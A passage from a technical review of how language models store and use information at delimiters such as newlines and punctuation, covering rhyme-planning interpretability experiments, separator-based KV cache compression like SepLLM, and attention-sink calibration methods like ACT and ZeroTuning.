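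This patch also addresses a weakness in Jacopin's feature count, which can miss information that the feature dictionary has no suitable feature for or splits among several. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant, and a search for features that promote whole rhyming words might overlook both. Jacopin also chose features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a finished line. Copying the newline's whole state includes all its information, whether or not a dictionary has a feature for it.

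Jacopin draws cautious conclusions. The feature count used one prompt per combination, the full-line test used one to four, and the whole-state patch covered a single model. He offers three explanations for finding no plan: the models are too small, the plan takes a form his features can't detect, or the models choose the rhyme only when they reach it. The patch makes the second much less likely for Gemma 2 2B, but the study doesn't distinguish between the other two, which could both be true.

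Hanna and Ameisen describe how a model can rhyme without preparing much in advance. In the larger Qwen3 models, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active late in the second line and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words in between did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words. By their definition, this is forward planning with little backward planning.

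### Two models that use the newline

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler form of steering that needs no transcoder. They averaged a model's states at one position over many lines with the same rhyme, and did this for two rhymes:

```
steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for new rhyme − average state for old rhyme)
```

They added this vector at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a clear effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui also singled out Gemma3 27B using patching, so two different interventions gave the same result for that model.

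Ma and Rui traced how the rhyme reaches the newline in that model. Patching the last word works well in early layers but stops working around layer 30, where patching the newline starts to work. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying from the last word to the newline. Transferring only the information these heads copied produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for transferring the newline's whole state at the best layer.

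Later tokens in Gemma3 27B can get the rhyme from either the newline or the last word. When Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to one of these positions, the model still planned its rhymes well, but it failed when they blocked both. In Gemma2 9B, two heads read the rhyme from both positions. Copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run into a normal one reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word in four couplets.

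Steering also changed the middle of the line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure this effect, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then had each model complete what was left. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line made that rhyme more likely.

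That seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result for Qwen3, but they used a stricter test, which was whether a line written under steering suited the new rhyme better than the original line did. A line can suit its rhyme slightly better than chance even if the model did little to prepare for it.

Neither Gemma model fully reproduces the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the newline held particular words. In one experiment, Maar and colleagues tried to make the models choose between the rhyming words "light" and "night". Steering at the newline changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. These models seem to keep mostly the sound of the rhyme at the newline. Maar and colleagues suggest that larger models may plan specific words more reliably.

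### The blank line between paragraphs

A blank line might prepare a whole paragraph in the same way. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tested this by moving a model's state into an almost empty prompt:

1. Run the model on a text and save its state at the blank line in every layer.
2. Give the same model a prompt that contains only a start marker and a blank line.
3. Replace the states at that blank line with the saved ones and let the model write.

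If the new text resembles the original next paragraph, the saved state must have held information about it. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average similarity was 0.43, compared with 0.20 for unrelated text and 0.82 for a fresh continuation of the full original text. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, slightly higher than the score from the blank line.

They then used Gemma-2-9B to find where this information appears, taking states from up to ten tokens on either side of the blank line. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. In one text that moved from blockchain to Mayan architecture, the second topic became detectable only at the blank line.

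The model may already have a plan for the next paragraph before the blank line, despite the low figure there. A state from the middle of a sentence about blockchain will make the model continue that sentence, so the plan might not appear in its output. The high figure after the blank line is unsurprising, since the second paragraph has already begun.

Pochinkov and colleagues also put blank lines in the wrong places. When a blank line came five tokens too early, similarity to the next paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.62 at the proper place and the usual 0.12. A blank line can therefore prompt the model to bring up the next topic before the paragraph is finished. The effect varied widely between tokens, and they conclude that it happens only in some cases. Their method shows only that a copy of the model can use this information in an empty prompt, so they leave open how much the model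 relies on it when it writes.

### Summarising the past or preparing the future

In a couplet, if the newline after a line ending in "light" stores "-ight", it both records the last sound and identifies the next rhyme. To separate these two functions, an experiment has to keep the past sound the same and vary whether the next line has to rhyme with it.

Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that fires on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it also tended to fire on the newline after the first line but not on the newline after the second. Both lines end in the same sound, so if each newline only summarised its line, the feature should fire on both. Instead, it fires where the model still has to produce a rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires on the rhyming words but on neither newline, and steering at the newline does not work in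 that model.

The Gemma feature also affects what the model writes. Maar and colleagues combined it with a feature for "-eep" to steer the newline after a line ending in "weep", and 832 of 1,000 continuations took the "-ight" rhyme. This is much better evidence of preparation than a probe provides, although it comes from one feature and one prompt. The distance between the newline and the rhyme also matters. Jacopin's injected "around" changed the start of the line after a newline but not its rhyme, as one would expect from an intervention that acts on the next word.

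Preparation is easiest to recognise when the stored word does not occur in the earlier text. Nainani and colleagues report such a case, in which Gemma-2-2B had to write a program that arranges digits into the largest possible number. At the first tab after the function's description, a feature for "sort" was active, although the model was about to write "digits". When they suppressed this feature, the model wrote "max" instead of "digits", never used "sort" and produced a program that failed its tests. The tab therefore held part of the solution before the model had written any of it, though only a token or two ahead.

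## Keeping only separators in the model's memory

If delimiters hold summaries of the text before them, a model should be able to discard that text and keep only the delimiters. This would save a lot of memory, because the KV cache stores a key and a value for every past token in every layer:

```
bytes per token = 2 vectors × layers × numbers per vector × bytes per number
CodeLlama-7B:     2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB
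```

At this rate, the caches for 32 conversations of 1,024 tokens each take up 16 GB. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the same figure in *Anchor Attention, Small Cache*, compared with only 14 GB for the model's weights. In many newer models, several heads share keys and values, which makes the cache several times smaller, but it still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Different conversations can rarely share a cache, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Keep the Cost Down*, a review of ways to shrink it.

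A large cache also slows the model down, because the processor has to read all of it to generate each new token. *DynSplit-KV* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading the cache took over 80% of the time when Llama2-13B ran with a 128,000-token context.

Most methods for shrinking the model's memory discard some entries, merge similar ones or store entries with less precision. FastGen, a method from 2023, could already keep punctuation in some heads. SepLLM, the best-known method of this kind, keeps it in all heads.

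### SepLLM's mask

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SepLLM*, noticed that Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended heavily to commas and full stops while it read a maths problem. They guessed that these marks had absorbed the text before them, and restricted each token to three groups of earlier tokens:

- the first few tokens of the text, which act as attention sinks
- all separators (full stops, commas, question and exclamation marks, colons, semicolons, spaces, tabs and newlines)
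- the n tokens just before the current one, its neighbours

A mask enforces this by setting every other attention score to −∞. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those tokens get no weight.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the mask with the text "ABC,DE.FG\n", in which each letter stands for a token and "\n" is a newline. Suppose the model keeps one initial token and two neighbours:

| Current token | Earlier tokens it can attend to | Hidden tokens |
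|---|---|---|
| D | A, C, comma | B |
| F | A, comma, E, full stop | B, C, D |
| Newline | A, comma, full stop, F, G | B, C, D, E |
| The token after the newline | A, comma, full stop, G, newline | B, C, D, E, F |

By the last row, the cache needs only five of its ten entries. B can still influence later tokens after the model discards it, because the comma attended to B earlier.

Besides the comma, neighbouring tokens can carry B forward by passing information along from layer to layer. StreamingLLM, which keeps only the initial tokens and the neighbours, has this route too. Comparing the two methods therefore isolates what the separators add, provided both keep the same number of entries.

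### Results without training

Chen and colleagues first applied the mask to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training. They tested it on MMLU and GSM8K. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, which the model solves step by step after eight worked examples. As a control, they also kept tokens at fixed intervals instead of the separators. Every version except the first kept three initial tokens.

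| Also kept in the cache | GSM8K | Share of cache | MMLU | Share of cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.79% | 100% | 65.72% | 100% |
| Separators and 256 neighbours (SepLLM) | 77.18% | 47.36% | 64.68% | 44.61% |
| 380 neighbours (StreamingLLM) | 70.89% | 47.54% | 63.39% | 52.50% |
| Every fourth token and 256 neighbours | 72.71% | 49.08% | 62.91% | 53.32% |
| Every fifth token and 256 neighbours | 70.43% | 45.64% | 62.33% | 50.20% |

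This is good evidence that the separators already held useful information, because the model lost only 0.6 points on GSM8K even though it had never needed to rely on them alone. The controls lost between 5 and 7 points with about the same amount of memory, so keeping evenly spaced tokens instead does not work as well. The differences on MMLU are much smaller, but SepLLM also used less of the cache there.

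The choice of separators also matters. With four common marks instead of all nine, GSM8K accuracy was 76.68% and the cache shrank to 37.92%. With only two, accuracy fell to 70.66%, although the cache was nearly the same size at 36.44%.

It is less certain that the separators stored the content of the discarded text. A GSM8K prompt ends with the problem to solve, which usually fits within the last 256 tokens, so the model can attend to it directly. The model loses most of the eight worked examples, which mainly show how to set out an answer. Newlines and colons might preserve that layout without storing anything about the calculations.

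The GSM8K scores partly support this reading. Chen and colleagues marked the answers both leniently, accepting the right number in any wording, and strictly, requiring the expected format. SepLLM scored 77.18% either way. Three rival methods, which choose tokens by how much attention they receive, scored 1 to 4 points lower under strict marking, apparently because some of their correct answers were in a different format.

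Chen and colleagues do not report a control like the one in Wang and colleagues' compression test, which processed the kept tokens without the surrounding text. If separators processed this way did as well as SepLLM's, the discarded text would have contributed nothing.

### Training with the mask

Chen and colleagues also trained Pythia-160m from scratch with the mask in place, on about 300 billion tokens. The models differed clearly on two of the downstream tests, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and SciQ (science questions).

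| Model | LAMBADA | SciQ | Share of cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 33.28% | 81.5% | 100% |
| StreamingLLM, 64 neighbours | 26.74% | 75.8% | 15.28% |
| SepLLM, 64 neighbours | 28.97% | 80.1% | 25.40% |
| SepLLM, 128 neighbours | 33.18% | 82.6% | 32.27% |

SepLLM with 128 neighbouring tokens matched the ordinary model while using a third of the cache. It also reached the same training loss with 28% less computation.

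SepLLM's advantage over StreamingLLM is hard to interpret because SepLLM had a larger cache. On LAMBADA, adding the separators gained 2.2 points and used another 10% of the full cache. Adding 64 more neighbours then gained 4.2 points and used another 7%. StreamingLLM might have closed much of the gap with an equally large cache, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

Training a model with the mask tests something different from the experiment on the untrained Llama model. During training, the mask blocks almost every other route from distant text, so gradient descent strongly favors putting information at the separators. Even a perfect result would therefore show only that a model can learn to store text there, not that ordinary models do so or that punctuation is a better place than any other. Chen and colleagues ran the fixed-interval control only on the untrained Llama model,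 so it can't show whether punctuation is the better place when a model is trained with the mask. A model trained to store text at every fifth token might do just as well.

A little training also helps existing models. After 200 steps of fine-tuning with the mask, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.63% on GSM8K under strict marking, compared with 77.26% for the original. The base version needed 500 steps and scored 55.95%, compared with 54.44% for its original. These differences may be noise, but they suggest that the remaining loss is easy to repair, at least on this benchmark.

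### A cache that stops growing

If the cache keeps every separator, it still grows with the text, only more slowly. For very long inputs, Chen and colleagues therefore set limits and divide the cache into four parts:

| Part | Contents | Maximum size |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The first tokens of the text | a |
| Separator | Separators from older text | s |
| Local window | The most recent tokens | w |
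| Past window | Tokens that have just left the local window | Whatever remains of the total, c |

New tokens enter the local window and push older ones into the past window. When the whole cache reaches c entries, the model moves the separators from the past window to the separator part and discards the other tokens in the past window. Once the separator part is full, the model also discards the oldest separators, according to the documentation for Hugging Face's *SepCache* code.

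From then on the cache follows a cycle. Just after a clear-out, it holds a + s + w entries. It then grows by one entry per token until it reaches c. Because the growth is linear, the average is halfway between the two:

```
average size = ((a + s + w) + c) / 2 = (w + c + a + s) / 2
```

With w = 256, c = 800, a = 4 and s = 64, the cache repeatedly grows from 324 entries to 800, then drops back to 324. Its average size is (256 + 800 + 4 + 64) / 2 = 562 entries, as Chen and colleagues report. StreamingLLM with the same limit stays at 800, so SepLLM uses about 30% less memory on average but the same amount at its peak.

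### Four million tokens without recall

Chen and colleagues ran this version on books totaling up to 4 million tokens. SepLLM predicted the text slightly better than StreamingLLM, and its predictions did not deteriorate as the text grew longer. With a limit of 324 entries, its perplexity was 37.1 at 1 million tokens and 33.9 at 4 million, compared with 39.5 and 36.1 for StreamingLLM.

In this run, the cache held 64 separators, at most 256 neighbouring tokens and the four initial tokens. If a separator comes every ten tokens or so, the 64 separators span about 640 tokens, so apart from the initial tokens, the cache contains nothing from more than about 900 tokens back. These figures therefore do not show that the model retains information from all 4 million tokens. The last few sentences are usually enough to predict the next word fairly well, so a model could have low perplexity here and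 still be unable to name a character from the previous chapter.

The comparison with full attention is even less informative. These are the perplexities of Llama-3-8B on the same collection of books:

| Length | Full attention | StreamingLLM | SepLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 302.6 | 31.5 | 28.3 |
| 64,000 tokens | 1,090.8 | 37.9 | 33.4 |

Full attention probably predicts text ten times worse because of how it numbers positions, not because it sees more of the text. Llama-3-8B was built for texts of up to 8,192 tokens, and beyond that, full attention has to use position numbers that were not used in training. SepLLM and StreamingLLM avoid the problem by numbering tokens by their place in the cache, so the numbers never exceed 800.

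When Chen and colleagues restored the original position numbers in a test on Wikipedia text, perplexity at 5,000 tokens rose from 13 to 426 for StreamingLLM and from 13 to 193 for SepLLM. The full-attention baseline therefore mostly measures how Llama-3-8B fails outside its range. A fair baseline would be a model trained on texts of 64,000 tokens or more.

The benefit of separators also varies between models. With Pythia-6.9B at 64,000 tokens, SepLLM had a perplexity of 15.8 and StreamingLLM had 15.9. The separators saved memory but hardly improved the predictions.

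### Looking for a needle

A better test of memory is to hide one fact, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and ask the model for it at the end. Chen and colleagues report that SepLLM finds the needle in most cases and StreamingLLM can't. They conclude that the separators near the needle must have stored the fact, because the needle's own tokens were no longer in the cache.

That doesn't follow from the experiment, because the SepLLM models in these tests used full attention in some layers. These were the first and last layers in Pythia-160m, and the first two and last two in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Those layers still had access to the needle's keys and values, so the model could have read the needle directly. The Llama model also kept 2,048 neighbouring tokens, which would include any needle near the end. StreamingLLM was tested only on Pythia and had no full-attention layers, so it lacked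 more than the separators. The comparison would have been much more useful if StreamingLLM had been given the same full-attention layers.

Tests of this kind are still worth running because they expose failures that an average score can hide. *KVDiagnosis* (2026), a benchmark for compressed caches, describes a case in which StreamingLLM kept a quarter of the cache but none of the evidence needed for the answer. The benchmark's hardest cases involve tracking the values of variables. Keeping the right positions is not always enough in these cases, because compression can also damage the states that link a variable to its value.

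### Tokens trained to hold a summary

If training can make a model store text wherever the attention mask leaves a path, the model can store it in tokens other than punctuation. In *Anchor-based Large Language Models* (2024), Pang, Ye and colleagues trained two versions of Llama2-7B on about a billion tokens. One stores each sequence at its full stop, and the other at a new token added to the end. This storage token, called the anchor, can attend only to its own sequence, and later text can attend to that sequence only through the anchor. After passing an anchor, the model discards the sequence's other tokens.

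They tested the models on eight question-answering benchmarks, with and without five solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | No examples | Five examples, full cache | Five examples, anchors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, no extra training | 65.8% | 69.1% | 52.1% |
| Trained with full stops as anchors | 64.6% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Trained with a new anchor token | 65.1% | 68.5% | 67.5% |

The new token reduced the examples from an average of 334 cache entries to 5. With a full cache, the examples raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, and the five anchors preserved 2.4 of those. Keeping the full stops took more entries, 32 on average, but preserved only 1.0 of a 3.2-point gain. Perhaps the new token works better because it has no other function, whereas a full stop also helps the model predict how the next sentence begins.

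The untrained model did worse with the anchors than with no examples, but this doesn't show that Llama2's full stops carried no information. Pang and colleagues' mask hides the first tokens of the prompt, and a model that loses its attention sink can fail whatever else the cache contains. The mask also removes neighbouring tokens in earlier sequences. SepLLM's mask is quite different, which could explain why its results without training seem to contradict this one.

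Pang and colleagues also tested anchors in different places. Accuracy was 67.5% with an anchor after each example, 57.6% with one every ten tokens and 57.8% with anchors at random places. They take this as evidence for placing anchors at natural boundaries. But the model had learned to use anchors at the ends of sentences, and both alternatives scored below the 65.1% it reached without any examples. Anchors in unfamiliar places must therefore have hurt accuracy, so the test provides little evidence about where a model could learn to store text if it were trained with anchors at fixed intervals.

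Discarding exact words hurts translation from German to English. The version with the new token scored 82.4 on a standard measure of translation quality with a full cache and 78.0 with only anchors cached. Keeping the full German sentence in the cache raised the score to 80.0.

Other methods use trained tokens where the text has a clear structure. *SONIC* (2026) adds several summary tokens to each past turn of a conversation and leaves the current question uncompressed. Zhang and colleagues add anchors to each line of a program. On three programming benchmarks, the models reached 97% to 110% of their original scores with about 30% of the cache.

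### Punctuation as an index

Punctuation can also help a model find text without replacing it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models*, divide the past into blocks of 16 tokens and compute one key for each block:

```
block key = λ × (average of all keys) + (1 − λ) × (average of punctuation keys)
```

The model compares the current token's query with these block keys and selects the K best blocks. The current token then attends to every token in those blocks, along with the start of the text and the most recent tokens. With λ = 0.5 and two punctuation marks in a block, each mark makes up 28% of the block key and every other token 3%. Selecting blocks this way saves computation but not memory, because the model may need any block later.

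They compared the method with InfLLM v2, which selects blocks in a similar way but ignores punctuation. Qwen3-8B, without extra training, searched for needles in texts of 32,000 tokens:

| Blocks selected | With punctuation | InfLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 88.8% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 98.0% |

The gains are modest but consistent, so punctuation keys probably contain some extra information about what is in a block. These gains are also easier to trust than SepLLM's needle results, because the two methods being compared differ in little besides the extra weight. A test that gives the extra weight to two random tokens per block would still help.

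The method's performance depends on which marks it treats as separators. A model trained with only English punctuation as separators scored 20.63 on a set of Chinese questions, below the 22.13 of ordinary attention. Adding Chinese punctuation raised the score to 22.22 but lowered the scores on two code tasks from 31.08 to 25.95 and from 35.14 to 31.20. The average over all tasks barely changed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that including every punctuation mark adds a lot of noise and suggest choosing a subset.

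### Compression that ignores punctuation

SepLLM's lead is much smaller against SnapKV, H2O and PyramidKV, which choose tokens by the attention they receive. With about 47% of the cache and lenient marking, these methods scored 76.50%, 76.27% and 75.82% on GSM8K, compared with SepLLM's 77.18%. The benchmark has 1,319 problems, so a gap of about one point could be chance. The three methods probably keep a lot of punctuation without selecting for it, since it attracts so much attention. SepLLM's main advantage over them may be that it is simpler and needs no attention scores to decide what to keep.

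Ye and colleagues compared several methods at a tighter limit of 10% of the cache. One of them, SentenceKV, uses punctuation to divide the text into sentences and retrieves the sentences that seem relevant. Quest and ChunkKV use blocks of fixed length. The table gives some of the scores on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs:

| Method | Questions about several documents (HotpotQA) | Summaries of government reports | Code completion (LCC) | Average of nine tasks |
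|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 43.72 | 32.59 | 55.18 | 42.72 |
| SentenceKV | 19.77 | 30.79 | 44.61 | 31.64 |
| Quest | 32.90 | 30.67 | 51.34 | 37.50 |
| ChunkKV | 37.40 | 32.75 | 39.51 | 36.63 |
| DynSplit-KV | 42.01 | 33.15 | 54.92 | 42.64 |

SentenceKV did worse on average than both methods with fixed blocks. Ye and colleagues attribute this to text in which punctuation doesn't mark the important boundaries, such as code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest losses were on questions about several documents, which are mostly ordinary prose. They tested their own version of SentenceKV, which kept only its way of splitting the text, so the original might do better.

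DynSplit-KV splits text at delimiters, but first measures how much each kind matters in that text. It performed nearly as well as the full cache. Reversing the order of importance lowered accuracy by up to 28.6% on some datasets. Delimiters can therefore be good places to divide a text, but a fixed list is a poor way to choose them.

Several recent methods use punctuation in this limited way. *SABlock* (2025) divides the text at commas and full stops before deciding which tokens to discard. *SemantiCache* (2026) merges similar tokens within each delimited segment and keeps the delimiters' states intact. Others avoid punctuation. *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026) argues that punctuation depends on the input's format and does not show whether the model's internal state has changed, so its method looks for bends in the path of the hidden states instead.

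*AnchorKV* (Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues, 2026) doesn't discard any tokens. It stores a few cache entries, called anchors, exactly and describes each of the others by its most similar anchor, with corrections where an error would affect the output most. These anchors need not summarise earlier text. The method makes the cache 20 times smaller, and a 70-billion-parameter model keeps 99% of its score. SepLLM's untrained version only halves the cache. The two methods were run on different tests, but a model evidently doesn't need to rely on punctuation to compress its memory well.

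### Code and lists of numbers

Code has plenty of newlines, but models differ in how much they attend to them. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each token received the most attention, leaving out the sinks at the start:

| Model | Share of cases in which a newline came first |
|---|---|
| CodeGPT (0.1 billion parameters) | 24.8% |
| PolyCoder (0.4 billion) | 32.4% |
| CodeGen (2 billion) | 90.8% |
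| CodeLlama (7 billion) | 78.2% |

They infer that models compress each line into its newline, although attention alone can't show this. Even in CodeLlama, a token other than the newline received the most attention about a fifth of the time. They expected a cache with only newlines to lose context, so they trained new anchors instead.

Small errors also matter more in code than in prose. *VeriCache* (2026) tested KVzip, a method that compressed the cache to a quarter of its size. The model's output still overlapped with the correct text by more than 75%, but almost none of its code edits were in a valid format, and fewer than 10% of its function calls were exactly right. KVzip is not a separator method, but perplexity and multiple-choice scores, which make up much of the evidence for SepLLM, could miss the same kind of damage.

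Lists of numbers pose a different problem, because a comma follows almost every number, as in "31, 7, 482". SepLLM would have to keep at least half of such a list, and each comma would need to preserve one number exactly. None of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks consists of tables or long lists, so we don't know how well this works. Zhang and colleagues tested StreamingLLM and H2O on lists of up to 512 items, asking whether the word "needle" was among them. Accuracy fell almost to zero on the longer lists. Guessing between "True" and "False" would give about 50%, so the models had probably lost the instructions as well as the word.

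Separators may also attract less attention when they are very frequent. In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about lists of up to 512 numbers, such as how many 1s a list contains. They replaced the ordinary separator with a newline at regular intervals, which didn't lengthen the prompt. The newlines received much more attention than the separators they replaced, and accuracy rose by an average of 35.6% in relative terms across nine models. This suggests that a separator is more useful to a model when it marks a group of items than when it follows every one. It doesn't prove that the newlines stored the numbers before them, since shorter rows may just be easier to count.

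## Reducing attention to sink tokens

Methods like SepLLM keep full stops and newlines in memory because models attend to them heavily. Other methods treat much of this attention as wasted and shift it to other tokens while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. Accuracy rose in several experiments, although it should fall if the model needs the information stored at full stops.

### Sinks in the middle of a prompt

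An early method of this kind is the Attention Calibration Technique (ACT). Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, developed it mainly on Llama2-7B-chat. They count a token as a sink in a given head if it receives more than five times the average attention:

```
average attention received by token i  >  5 / N     (N tokens in the prompt)
```

The film prompt has 28 tokens, so a token in it would need an average weight above 0.18. This is far looser than the factor of 1,000 that Su and colleagues give as an example. Yu and colleagues applied their rule to 100 samples from each of 18 datasets:

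| Token | Times it counted as a sink | Share of all sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 1,621,135 | 48.2% |
| Full stop | 958,992 | 28.5% |
| Newline | 636,902 | 18.9% |
| Colon | 65,078 | 1.9% |

Full stops and newlines together made up almost as many sinks as the start token. But text contains many full stops, so these shares don't measure how likely any one of them is to be a sink. The model has 1,024 heads, which gives about 1.84 million pairs of head and sample. The start token was a sink in about 88% of those pairs, while there was only about one full-stop sink for every two pairs. In a prompt with several full stops, most are therefore probably not sinks in a typical head.

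*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a similarly modest effect, with each boundary token, such as a newline or punctuation mark, receiving 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as a content token. This attention came from different queries than the attention to the start token, so boundary tokens were not just substituting for it. They also had ordinary values in the coordinates where massive activations occur, with a median of 0.71 compared with 0.73 for content tokens. A few boundary tokens may still become sinks in the same way as the first token, but the typical one apparently does not.

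### Moving attention from full stops to words

ACT works in three steps:

1. In each selected head, find the sinks other than the start token.
2. Multiply the attention they receive by a factor below one, normally 0.4.
3. Share the freed attention among the non-sink tokens, in proportion to the attention they already have.

For example, suppose a head attends to five tokens and the full stop is a sink:

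| Token | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Full stop | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| "loved" | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| "it" | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| "I" | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Reducing the full stop's attention weight frees 0.18, which is divided among the three words in proportion to their original weights. Those weights total 0.30, and "loved" has half of that, so it receives half of the freed attention. Each word ends up with 1.6 times its original weight.

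Yu and colleagues first did this to one head at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU. They left out the first two layers and the last layer, where attention follows different patterns. Accuracy rose in over 76.8% of cases and fell by up to 0.39% in others. Only about half of the heads should have improved if the change made no real difference, but every head was tested on the same questions, so the results are not independent. For instance, a slight shift towards one answer letter could look like an improvement in hundreds of heads.

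Changing some heads lowers accuracy, so ACT has to choose which ones to change. It tries the three steps on each head separately, using held-out questions with known answers, and keeps the heads that raise accuracy when changed. Choosing heads therefore requires labelled data, even though no weights change. Yu and colleagues used 1,000 labelled samples per dataset. With 300, ACT did not improve MMLU accuracy. The search also takes a lot of compute. Llama2-7B-chat has 928 heads in the eligible layers, so choosing heads for a group of seven datasets takes about 6.5 million test runs.

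These are the average gains without demonstrations in the prompt:

| Model | Seven multiple-choice datasets (points) | Seven classification datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | +1.72 | +1.29 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | +2.61 | +3.16 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.79 | +0.74 |
| Llama-30B | +7.30 | +5.12 |

Llama-30B gained the most, but it started from an oddly low score. On PIQA, where each question has two possible answers, it scored 55.4% before calibration, compared with 63.2% for the much smaller Llama2-7B-chat. The prompt may have suited Llama-30B badly, which would have left ACT more room to improve its score. On MMLU, Llama2-7B-chat gained only 0.32 points, from 46.50% to 46.82%.

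Yu and colleagues also varied step 3 on MMLU. When they shared the freed attention equally among all tokens, accuracy was 46.49%, no better than without ACT. Reducing attention to sinks was therefore not enough by itself, and ACT's small gain seems to have come from strengthening the tokens that each head already favoured.

### Rescaling only the first token

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, leave full stops alone and change only the attention to the first token. They multiply its weight a₀ by a factor γ, then divide all the weights by their new total, D, so that they add up to 1 again:

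```
D   = γa₀ + (1 − a₀) = 1 + (γ − 1)a₀
a₀′ = γa₀ / D
aᵢ′ = aᵢ / D                      (every other token i)

aᵢ′ − aⱼ′ = (aᵢ − aⱼ) / D
```

If γ is below 1, D is also below 1, so the differences between the other tokens grow and attention becomes sharper. If γ is above 1, the differences shrink and attention becomes flatter. With the weights from the earlier example:

| Token | Original | γ = 0.5 (D = 0.8) | γ = 2 (D = 1.4) |
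|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.571 |
| Full stop | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.214 |
| "loved" | 0.150 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| "it" | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.071 |
| "I" | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.036 |

"Sharper" is slightly misleading, because the proportions don't change. The full stop has twice the weight of "loved" in every column. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, ZeroTuning scales the head's output by a factor of 1/D without changing its direction. ACT also changes the direction, because it strengthens the words relative to the full stop.

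Han and colleagues prove that the effect grows with a₀, which makes a sink a good place to intervene. Their proof holds the difference between two other tokens fixed. In practice, the other tokens have less weight to share as a₀ rises, so the absolute change in the head's output is largest in the middle of the range. For γ = 0.5:

| First token's original weight | Total weight on other tokens, before | After | Increase |
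|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Heads at the bottom of this table may also matter least before any change to γ. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and removing those that attended most to the start token consistently had little effect on MMLU accuracy. Lowering γ in such a head amplifies output that the model hardly used.

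### Choosing the factor with or without labels

Han and colleagues tested heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time with γ = 1.5, which increased each head's attention to the first token. This improved accuracy for some heads and lowered it for others. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, more heads benefited from an increase than from a decrease. The opposite was true on MMLU. Which heads benefit from less attention to a sink therefore depends on the task.

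ZeroTuning has two versions. The supervised version uses 500 labelled examples to sort the heads into these two groups, then searches for the factor that gives the highest accuracy when applied to the larger group. The other version needs no labels. It chooses the heads and the factor that minimise the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, where p is the probability of each possible token:

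```
H = −Σ p log p
```

Two equally likely answers give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, so a lower value means a more confident model. A confident model can still be wrong, and Han and colleagues found that minimising entropy on a single question often selected a wrong or invalid answer. Averaged over a dataset, however, the factor with the lowest entropy also gave high accuracy:

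| Dataset | Unmodified model | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 73.2% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 45.4% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 69.6% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| MMLU | 67.4% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 39.4% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| Average | 59.0% | 67.5% | 67.0% |

Reducing attention to the first token improves accuracy on some datasets and lowers it on others. Accuracy on BoolQ and LogiQA improved with less attention to this sink, but the largest gain, on SST-2, came from more attention to it. When Han and colleagues used γ = 0.6 in every head, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 73.2% to 53.8%, and the average over seven classification datasets fell from 59.7% to 56.8%.

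When the factor γ is close to zero, the model tends to repeat a single answer in a loop, which fits the view that heads need somewhere to put surplus attention. The model has trouble following complex instructions when γ is very large.

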